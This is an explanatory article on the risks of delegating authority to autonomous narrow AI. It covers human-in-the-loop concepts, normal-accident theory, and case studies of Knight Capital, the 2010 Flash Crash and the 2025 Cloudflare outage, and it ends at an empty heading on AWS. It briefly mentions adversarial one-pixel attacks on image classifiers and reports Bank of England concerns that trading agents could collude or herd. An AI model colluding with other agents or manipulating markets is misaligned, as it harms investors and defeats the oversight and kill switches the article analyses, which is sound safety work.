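# Risks from autonomous narrow AI: what goes wrong when machines judge and act without a human, and where to set limits

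## What it means to give authority to a narrow AI system

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software that performs one kind of task, using fixed rules or a trained model, and cannot apply its skill to other tasks. Chess engines, spam filters, share-trading programs and the software that steers a driverless car are all narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that can work on any problem.

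Most narrow systems do little harm when they err, because a person reads the output before anything happens. Giving a system authority means letting it act on its output, for example by placing an order, blocking traffic, sending a debt notice or launching an interceptor. A mistake can then take effect before anyone has seen it. People have given systems this authority in share trading, internet infrastructure, industrial control, driving, welfare administration, air defence and nuclear warning. Some of these systems were trained models. Others were simple rule-following programs, which did a great deal of damage even though few people would call them intelligent.

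### Capability, autonomy and authority

Suppose a company receives several thousand invoices a month and buys a program to deal with them. The first version recommends payments by listing the invoices that look due, and a clerk makes each payment by hand. The second proposes payments by filling in payment orders, which the clerk approves or rejects. The third executes payments as soon as it matches an invoice to a purchase order, and the clerk has a log to read. The part of the software that reads invoices could be identical in all three versions, with the same error rate, since the company has changed only how much happens before a person looks.

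Capability is how well a system does its task, and autonomy is how far it runs without a person's involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes them in roughly this way but notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. That is a mistake if autonomy is something a designer chooses, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) maintains. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's remaining role, then sketches how one example agent, with its capability held fixed, would handle the same request at each level (help with understanding the economic effect of generative AI in the United States). Greater skill does not make a system more autonomous unless somebody also decides to stop checking it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise holds that autonomy rises only as outside direction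 becomes rarer or weaker.

A system's authority is the range of decisions it may make, while its autonomy is how independently it makes them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) draws this distinction for supply chains. A program that pays the electricity bill every month without anyone looking has a lot of autonomy but very little authority. A program that can move any sum between any of the company's accounts, but only after a director has signed, has a lot of authority and very little autonomy.

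Most of this recent literature concerns general-purpose agents built on language models, but the distinctions apply equally to a narrow system such as a thermostat. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states them formally. Let *K* be the set of actions a system can technically produce, given its software, tools and credentials. Let *A* be the ceiling that its principal (the person or firm it acts for) has declared. The actions the system may take at any moment lie within *A*, and expanding *K* does not expand *A*. The paper gives the example of a research agent that can construct a valid order to a stockbroker but has no permission to place it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the same idea in a grading scheme for organisations, in which an agent's capability level is one factor in how much autonomy they allow it.

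Delegated authority is the set of actions a system is both permitted and technically able to take on someone's behalf. The actions to watch are those it is able but not permitted to take. A written policy prevents these only while the software works as intended, and a bug or an intruder can bypass it. Engineers therefore try to build the limit into the credential itself. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner named Alice issues her trading agent a token that allows trades up to $50,000 between two set times and then expires. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends the principle to systems that pass work on to other systems. Each hands over only the permissions the sub-task needs, which can be as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a database, so that a breach of one system doesn't spread to the others.

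### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The usual shorthand for human involvement places the person relative to a loop of machine action. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch and intervene. A human out of the loop can do neither in time. The invoice program can stand in any of these relations to its clerk:

| What the program does | What the clerk does | Where the clerk stands |
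|---|---|---|
| Lists invoices that look due | Makes each payment | In the loop |
| Prepares payment orders | Approves or rejects each one | In the loop |
| Sends payments, with an hour's delay before they clear | Watches the log and can cancel | On the loop |
| Sends payments that clear at once | Reads the log next morning | Out of the loop |

An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one, which covers the bottom two rows. Those rows differ in the time to stop, which is the number of minutes between a system's first wrong action and the moment a person or a device halts it. The largest possible loss is the number of payments per minute, times the limit on each payment, times the minutes to stop. If the program sends 20 payments a minute of up to $2,000 each, and the clerk needs 15 minutes to halt it, the company can lose $600,000. At one payment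 a minute, with the same time to stop, it can lose at most $30,000. An automatic stop, a device that halts the system at a preset limit without waiting for a person, could hold the loss to $50,000 at either speed.

A clerk can take a quarter of an hour to press the button that stops a payment program, because the clerk first has to notice the odd payments, rule out an ordinary busy day, and remember how to shut the program down. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a switch is no use to an operator who lacks information. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also used the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who could have drowned while he searched his master's books for the spell that stops the broom.

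Putting the clerk back in the loop helps only if the clerk checks the machine's output. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept that output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Someone who has approved four thousand correct payment orders in a row will probably approve the next one. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018), describes operators who were nominally in the loop and authorised wrong requests out of habit. It also cites research linking automated safety systems to blanket trust in the machine and more risk-taking by its users. Maas thinks a human in the loop can still be a fairly effective fail-safe when a decision is not urgent and an organisation of people has to carry it out, as with a prison sentence. He has less faith in a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene, when the system acts very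 fast.

Diplomats and campaigners debating autonomous weapons use a more demanding standard called "meaningful human control", which means that a person must understand, direct and be able to stop the system's use of force. They disagree about exactly what that requires.

### Why people delegate

The company has good reasons to move down the table. A program works through the night, and the thousandth invoice costs hardly more to process than the first. It also applies the same rule to every supplier, whereas two clerks might apply it differently. Wiener granted in 1960 that, within a limited range of operation, machines already acted far faster than people and carried out the details more precisely. In 2018 Maas listed object recognition and speech transcription among the tasks in which narrow systems had matched or beaten people. If the program makes fewer mistakes than the clerk, requiring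 the clerk's approval may slow the work and make it worse.

Designs that leave people little time to intervene usually exist because they offer extra functionality and efficiency (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of Canadian nuclear reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving than the American type but far less efficient. Competition also encourages designs that leave little time to intervene. A trading firm that waits for a person to approve each order loses to one that does not, and Maas expects the same to happen in cyberspace and on the battlefield.

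Because a program applies its rules consistently, a wrong rule spoils every invoice the program processes in the same way, so none looks out of place. A clerk who misunderstands a rule spoils only the invoices on one desk, and a colleague may notice.

### Four sources of failure

A bug is a fault in a system's own code, rules or configuration. For example, a program might strip the punctuation from a German invoice for 1.250,00 euros and pay 125,000. Maas cites estimates that the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, so a modest program of 20,000 lines would have 300 to 1,000. Testing finds many of these, but nobody can show that it has found them all.

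Infection is hostile or self-spreading code, or corrupted data, that changes what a system does. For example, if an intruder replaces the bank details in a supplier's record, a payment can pass every check and still go to the intruder. Trained models are also vulnerable to small changes in their input. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes image classifiers that fail after someone alters as little as one pixel, which a casual observer would never notice.

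Other errors arise from the interaction of components that each work as designed. Suppose the payment program resends any payment the bank has not confirmed within thirty seconds, and the bank's computer takes forty when it is busy. Each resend makes the bank busier, so more confirmations arrive late and the program resends more payments. An engineer who inspected either side alone would find no fault. Williams and Yampolskiy recount a real case from the early days of computer control, known as "bursting". An adaptive controller, which keeps re-estimating its model of the machinery it runs, could work steadily for a long time and then break into violent oscillation. Steady running gave the controller too little information to estimate its coefficients, so they drifted until the system became unstable. The oscillation then supplied rich data, the estimates recovered, and the system settled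 down again.

Finally, a system can correctly follow a wrong rule. Wiener's example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In the invoice office, management might tell the program to pay everything under $500 without matching it to an order, because matching costs more than the occasional loss. If fraudsters find out and send invoices for $499, the program will pay them as instructed.

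A wrong rule can be hard to tell from a bug, since a bug may also be in a rule. A workable test is to show the owner the instruction in plain language and ask whether it is the one they meant to give. If it is, the fault is a wrong rule, and software testing will not find it, because testers check the program against the instruction.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the standard vocabulary for failures of interaction after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed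 their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways its operators did not foresee, and tightly coupled if a failure in one part reaches the next too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, because its failures are easy to understand but impossible to contain. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has both properties, and a fault can quickly surface in a part of the process that seems unrelated. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on an American government website about patient safety, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has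 begun. Many health care organisations are complex, but by that standard only hospitals are tightly coupled.

The runaway payments show how complexity and coupling combine. The complexity is the unforeseen link between late confirmations and the bank's workload, and the coupling comes from the thirty-second timer. With a one-day timer, the link would still exist, but the clerk would find a few duplicate payments in the morning and telephone the bank.

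Perrow held that systems with both properties will sooner or later have accidents that no one can foresee or prevent, and that society should give up some of these systems. Dulac and colleagues accept his two dimensions but reject his fatalism. They think he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity, and neglected simplifying and loosening the design. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers did both, dividing the sky into sectors that barely interact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Accidents of Perrow's kind are also rarer than the fame of his theory suggests. *Accidents, Normal* does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* among them, and attributes all three to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. When an automated system fails,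 an ordinary bug or a bad management decision is therefore a better first guess than an obscure interaction.

Safety devices are part of the system too. Dulac and colleagues describe an accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium installed as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Maas extends the point to software monitors and tripwires, which can fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody planned. An automatic stop therefore needs the same scrutiny as the program it guards, because it also acts without human approval and can halt the wrong thing.

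### How serious is the danger?

Wiener gave the paper as a lecture in December 1959, when the best example of a learning machine played checkers and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He argued that people might be able in principle to criticise such machines, but that the criticism could come long after it was useful. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch weapons in a nuclear war. Since nobody could train them on real wars, their makers would use war games, and a machine might then win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. He warned that if we cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want. If a machine is slow, or its owner can undo its actions, the owner has a chance to find out whether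 its purpose is the right one.

In 2013, George Dvorsky applied this worry to networked systems in Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*. He expected the first catastrophe to come from a narrow system running out of control, in the 2040s if not sooner, and was more concerned about the speed of the damage than the system's power. The possibilities he lists include a dead electric grid and a global economic collapse, but his documented cases are less severe. The Morris worm of 1988, a program a student wrote to measure the size of the internet, disrupted thousands of computers. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell about 9 per cent within minutes, then recovered more than half of the loss; high-speed trading programs made the fall worse. In 2011, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Watson's mistake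 did no damage because Watson had no authority over anything except its next answer, and that supports Dvorsky's argument better than his list of disasters does.

Maas offers a mechanism instead of a scenario. He argues that narrow AI meets both of Perrow's conditions, perhaps more fully than nuclear power or aviation, because it is opaque, often part of a network, and quick to act. He adds that operators may not recognise near misses and so get few warnings. Maas is arguing by analogy, without a count of AI accidents to show that they follow Perrow's pattern, and he describes his remedies as largely speculative.

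A related fear is that if one AI system comes to run a power grid or much of the internet, because one is cheaper than many, a single bug or virus could take it all down. Optimists reply that ordinary regulation and engineering will deal with this danger, because anyone can see it coming and the public already distrusts AI. The flash crash weakens that reply, since it happened in a closely regulated market.

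Williams and Yampolskiy, who work in AI safety, take the most modest view of the risk. They write that, with current technology, an AI can do harm only to the extent that people put power directly in its control. They quote an earlier judgement that safety failures in narrow AI are "at the same level of importance as in general cybersecurity", but that AGI would pose a fundamentally different problem. Their survey of a public database is consistent with this view. Of 92 recorded incidents, 8 involved malicious intent, and most of the rest appear to have been accidents.

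This is right about where the limit comes from, and it usefully corrects Dvorsky. How reassuring it is depends on how much power people have handed over. Williams and Yampolskiy themselves single out autonomous weapons, because a machine that kills when it works properly is far more dangerous in an accident than one that harms only when it breaks. The damage also does not always stay within the permissions of the system that failed. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents* that machine learning can fail unpredictably and cripple the larger system that contains it. For example, a payment program with a strict $50,000 limit can still jam the ledger that the payroll depends on.

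Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 5 per cent for every risk, even with pragmatic safeguards. Catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures do not settle how risky narrow AI is. Saeri and colleagues caution that they are averages of belief, and they cover AI of every sort, with the highest for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. The panel also listed information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors. This is more relevant to narrow AI, because software in all three already acts faster than people can check it.

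## Automated trading: Knight Capital, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital Americas, a stockbroking firm in New Jersey, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the market. The program followed fixed rules and did not learn. Knight let it place orders without human approval, and it placed millions of wrong ones in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it.

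The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the loss, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually detailed account of what happened inside the firm.

### The router and its disused code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders because one exchange often has too few shares on offer to fill an order. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might buy 300 in one place and 700 in another. The customer's order is called the "parent" and the pieces are its "children".

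Power Peg, an old function in the router, counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the count reached the parent order's total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and nobody tested Power Peg afterward. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so if an order started it again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order had been filled.

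This did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange scheduled its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, to open on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" sent the order to the new scheme if the server had the new code, but started Power Peg if the server had the old code.

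Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

### Forty-five minutes

At about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began sending e-mails to a group of Knight's staff that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff did not generally read them. Taking the router offline before the opening would have cost the firm little more than some missed business.

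When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not send this information to the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unintended shareholdings in 80 of the companies. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them back.

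At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm's systems could not match to any customer's order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, produced no automatic alerts, and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. These people were formally on the loop but, like Wiener's operator, knew too little to use the switch well.

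Knight's technicians made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. The trouble had started on the new code's first day of use, so they reasonably guessed that this code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. But the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and orders carrying the reused flag now started it there too. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market, although they didn't need to find the fault before disconnecting it.

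Knight's trades also cost some other investors money and benefited others. In 37 of the companies, its trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes and the share price moved by more than 10 per cent. Investors who bought or sold those shares at the time got a better or worse price for reasons unrelated to the companies.

### Rate of loss and time to stop

The sum worked out earlier for the invoice program applies to Knight in a simpler form:

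*damage = rate of loss × time to stop*

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the rate had been constant, an automatic stop after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million.

Knight could have stopped the router much sooner. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could halt the router. The final long and short positions totaled about $6.65 billion, so the account grew by roughly $148 million a minute. At that pace, it passed the limit in less than a second.

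| When the router stops | Unwanted position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit (0.8 seconds) | $2 million | about $140,000 |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| After 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes (what happened) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The first three rows assume a constant rate and ignore orders already on their way to an exchange. The true rate must have varied and probably rose, because only one server was faulty at first and the repair made the others faulty too. With a rising rate, an early stop would have prevented an even larger share of the loss. If the rate had climbed steadily from zero, for example, the first minute would have accounted for only 1/2025 of the total, or about $230,000.

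Knight's senior staff noticed the problem at the opening, so a louder alarm at 9:30 might have helped very little. Diagnosis took most of the 45 minutes. A useful automatic stop does not wait for a diagnosis. The SEC described a simple example, a check that compares the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. A parent order for 1,000 shares should never produce purchases of 1,001. This check would have caught the fault on the first order that Power Peg overfilled.

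Most of Knight's safeguards checked orders before they reached the router, and the 212 orders were valid. One control did keep the price of child orders within 9.5 per cent of the market price at the time the parent order arrived, but it did not apply to orders received before the opening for use in the opening auction, as these were. The counter limited how much the router could trade for a customer, and when Knight moved it, no control outside the program enforced that limit.

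Halting trading at the account's $2 million limit might have needlessly left customers' orders unfilled on a busy but normal day, because the account held several kinds of positions. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. The firm was evidently willing to risk unnecessary halts in some cases, but it had not set up the same safeguard for the router.

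### The rule that Knight broke

American law already required most of what Knight lacked. The SEC adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its first requirements from July 2011, more than a year before the loss. Under the rule, any broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders exceeding a preset credit or capital limit, as well as erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an unreasonable price or size. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

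Knight had checked itself against the rule and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, the check consisted largely of listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

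Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, generated automatic price quotes from it on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send out bad orders for other reasons.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, in the SEC's first action under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers should take each component of each system and "ask themselves what would happen if the component malfunctions". WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to its clients, pointed out that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to learn from the case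 how the SEC interpreted it. The penalty was under 3 per cent of the $460 million Knight had already lost. If the risk of a loss that large did not lead a firm to install a stop, the risk of another $12 million would hardly do so. The rule's value must therefore lie mainly in making firms look for the gap beforehand, which it failed to do at Knight because the firm treated the review as an inventory.

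### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Knight could have prevented its own loss with one working limit. That was not true of the Flash Crash two years earlier, when no single firm's system had broken down. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a 2010 report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The economists Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own study of the trading records.

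Investors were already nervous that day about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund group used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

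Such a rule was presumably chosen because volume is usually a fair guide to how much a market can absorb. On 6 May it was misleading because fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and resold them within seconds, often to one another, and each resale added to the volume. If such trading doubles the volume in one minute, a program of this kind sells twice as much in the next, even though there are no new buyers. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

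The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. By then the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the price then dropped 12.75 points, just over 1 per cent, in about half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts.

At 2:45:28 on 6 May, the exchange's software automatically suspended trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It does this when a chain reaction among stop orders would move the price more than 6 points. Stop orders are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. During the pause, people and programs can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, and the market reopens with an auction. The price steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08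 it was nearly back where it had started.

The pause was probably the main reason the fall ended. The selling program still had some 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45, but buyers had run short, and the pause gave them time to come back. It covered only the E-mini, however. Shares and funds kept trading elsewhere, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary investors, went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before.

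### How far were fast traders to blame?

The staff report did not name the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that many outlets had identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The company replied that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

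Critics of high-frequency trading thought this put too little blame on the fast firms. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, called their rapid reselling "hot potato volume" and said that high volume was not a reliable sign that traders could sell in a market. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, the broker Joe Saluzzi went further, blaming back-and-forth selling for giving "an illusion of a liquid market".

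Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast firms changed their behaviour when prices fell. Using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with the account on each side, they measured how the fast firms' holdings moved with the price from second to second. They found no significant change during the fall, although the slower market makers, who make their money by standing ready to buy and sell, did change their behaviour. Fast firms and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the 75,000 that the fund group wanted to sell.

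This shows that the fast firms did not panic, but they may still have made things worse. The same study shows that they habitually traded just ahead of price changes. On the three earlier days they accounted for 34 per cent of purchases made by accepting a price already on offer, but 58 per cent of the last hundred contracts bought this way before the price rose. Buying the last cheap contracts and reselling them is a small nuisance when there are plenty of other traders. When buyers are scarce, the same habit uses up the remaining demand sooner, so the fast firms could do more harm on 6 May than on 5 May without changing how they traded.

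The official account and this study are also not independent. The staff report drew on an early version of the paper, and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Outsiders have disputed parts of the official account. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the large seller never sent orders that trade immediately, but a later academic study found that half of the seller's orders did.

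### Halts for a whole market

The market access rule might not have stopped the 2010 seller. Its order was large but deliberate, and a firm with enough capital could have sent it without breaching any limit. When a fall arises from trading between firms, regulators halt trading if prices drop too far. American share markets now stop trading when prices have fallen by 7 per cent, and again at 13 and 20 per cent, according to Fortune (2020). A fall of about 9 per cent, as in 2010, would cross the first threshold.

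Price halts have the same main advantage as the five-second pause, which is that nobody has to know the cause. But they stop honest sellers along with runaway programs, and they miss some failures. A market-wide halt would not have helped against Knight, because the firm bought and sold in nearly equal amounts and its effects on an average of share prices would largely have cancelled out. The market therefore needs a stop, and each firm also needs its own, close to the point where its orders leave.

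### Trading systems that learn

Knight's router and the 2010 selling program both followed rules that a person could have read in advance. A trained model has no such rules to read, and several firms may use the same one. Evidence about older automated trading is mixed. SEC staff reported in 2020 that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might worsen periods of stress.

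The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, devoted *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) to AI. A year later, the committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). One reason was that firms thought such systems too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risk to grow, possibly fast. It also worried about incentives, because a firm that deploys a trading agent keeps the profit while everyone in the market bears the cost of sharper price swings. It asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

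The main fear is that many agents will do the same thing at once. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when trading agents would "herd", and whether changing the goals their makers give them could prevent it (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Limits on individual firms do not solve this problem. Forty firms could each have a working $50 million limit, but if their agents all sold at once, they could still sell $2 billion between them, slightly more than the 2010 program sold in its thirteen minutes.

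Breeden returned to the subject at a conference in Portugal in June 2026. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that officials were considering "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a critical commentary on the speech, quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes "is unlikely to be realistic". Knight's system made nearly 1,500 executions a second in 2012, too many for a person to check each one.

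In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that autonomous trading agents might collude, threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, and make prices more volatile (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's own assessment that month looked at agents in different institutions responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

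These forecasts are not based on any crash caused by learning agents. The proposed kill switch also has a practical problem that the older halts avoid. If it acts only when a model is faulty, somebody must first decide that the model is faulty, and Knight spent most of its 45 minutes on diagnosis. A halt triggered by price alone works equally well whether the sellers are people, programs with fixed rules or trained models.

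## Automated internet infrastructure: the Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a large part of the web stopped working for about three hours because Cloudflare, an American internet company, sent a faulty file to its own servers. The file reached every machine on Cloudflare's network because the system that distributes such files worked as intended, whereas Knight's faulty update had missed one server out of eight.

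Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages and blocking attacks. About 20 per cent of all websites use its services, according to W3Techs data cited in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). La Nación's *Cloudflare tiene problemas de funcionamiento que afectan a media internet* reports that its network covers 330 cities.

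### A score for every visitor

Many requests for web pages come from bots, programs that fetch pages automatically. Search engines use them to index the web, and criminals use them to try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's Bot Management service gives each request a score from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a person). Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that a machine-learning model produces most of these scores. The model uses traits of the request, such as the technical details a browser sends with it, to estimate the probability that a person sent it, and Cloudflare converts that probability into the score.

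The website's owner decides what happens next by writing a rule. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* suggests blocking requests that score 1 and giving those that score 2 to 29 a test that people can pass. A stricter rule in the same guide blocks everything below 30 except known good bots. Once the rule is on, Cloudflare applies it without asking the owner. A visitor with a low score gets no page, and the owner can find out only afterwards, from a log.

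The guide also advises owners to study their traffic first, start small and raise the threshold over time. This is a sensible way to give authority to a model that is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't protect against the model producing no scores at all.

### How a permission change became an outage

Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually frank report on the outage within a day, with times in UTC. Cloudflare's bot-detection model uses a list of traits, called features. Cloudflare's software rebuilt this list from a database every five minutes and sent it to every server to help the model keep up with new kinds of bots.

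At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on the database as part of an effort to control access more precisely. The program that built the file queried the columns of a table by name without specifying the database. Before the change, its account could see only one table with that name. Afterwards it could also see the underlying tables that held the data, so the query returned the same features more than once.

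The report says the file doubled in size. The model used about 60 features, and the bot software had room for 200, so doubling to 120 would have done no harm. But the bad file contained more than 200, and the report does not explain the difference.

The software reserves memory for the features in advance, and the limit of 200 keeps it from using up the server's memory. But the programmers had assumed that no file would exceed the limit, and had written no code to handle one that did.

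The effects differed between customers because Cloudflare was moving them from an older proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites, to a newer one. The newer proxy crashed, and visitors to sites using it saw an error page. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

### What a score of zero did to visitors

Zero is not on the scale from 1 to 99. In Cloudflare's documentation it means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request, and a note adds that such a request is not necessarily safe or human. But zero is also a number smaller than 30. The effect on a real visitor therefore depended on how the site's owner had phrased the rule:

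| The site's rule | A person with a score of zero |
|---|---|
| Block if the score is exactly 1 | Gets in |
| Test if the score is from 2 to 29 | Gets in without a test |
| Block if the score is below 30 | Gets no page |
| No rule that uses the score | Gets in as usual |

Someone with an ordinary browser might have scored 80 before the fault and zero after it. A site with the strict rule would then have blocked her as if she were certainly a bot. Sites with the milder rules let everyone in, including bots, and their owners had little reason to notice because nothing visibly broke.

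A site owner could have ended the blocking by switching the rule off, but the login page for Cloudflare's control panel used the company's own test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published that December, that customers who were not already logged in could not get in. The outage disrupted services including ChatGPT, X, Spotify and Uber, according to Feng (2025) in *Cloudflare’s Nov 18 Outage, Translated and Dissected*.

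### Why it took three hours

The report puts the first failures at 11:20 in its text and at 11:28 in its timeline. An automated test detected them at 11:31, and engineers began work a minute later. They then spent about two hours mostly investigating the wrong causes.

Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack because the errors came and went. Cloudflare was changing the permissions on one part of the database at a time, and the program that built the feature file could send its query to any part. If a third of the database had the new permissions, roughly one file in three would be bad, and the next good file would restore the network. Faults inside a company's own software seldom come and go like this, and very large attacks had recently been in the news. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate equipment, also went down at about the same time, but this turned out to be a coincidence.

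By 13:05 engineers had reduced the damage by moving some internal services back to an older version of the proxy. At 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the cause. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, put an earlier good file in the queue and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06.

Cloudflare took just over three hours from 11:28 to stop the failure, four times as long as Knight took. *Code Orange* says the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the original timeline. It also says that Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff away from the tools they needed. As at Knight, the fix was quick once someone had found the cause.

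### The AWS outage of October 2025

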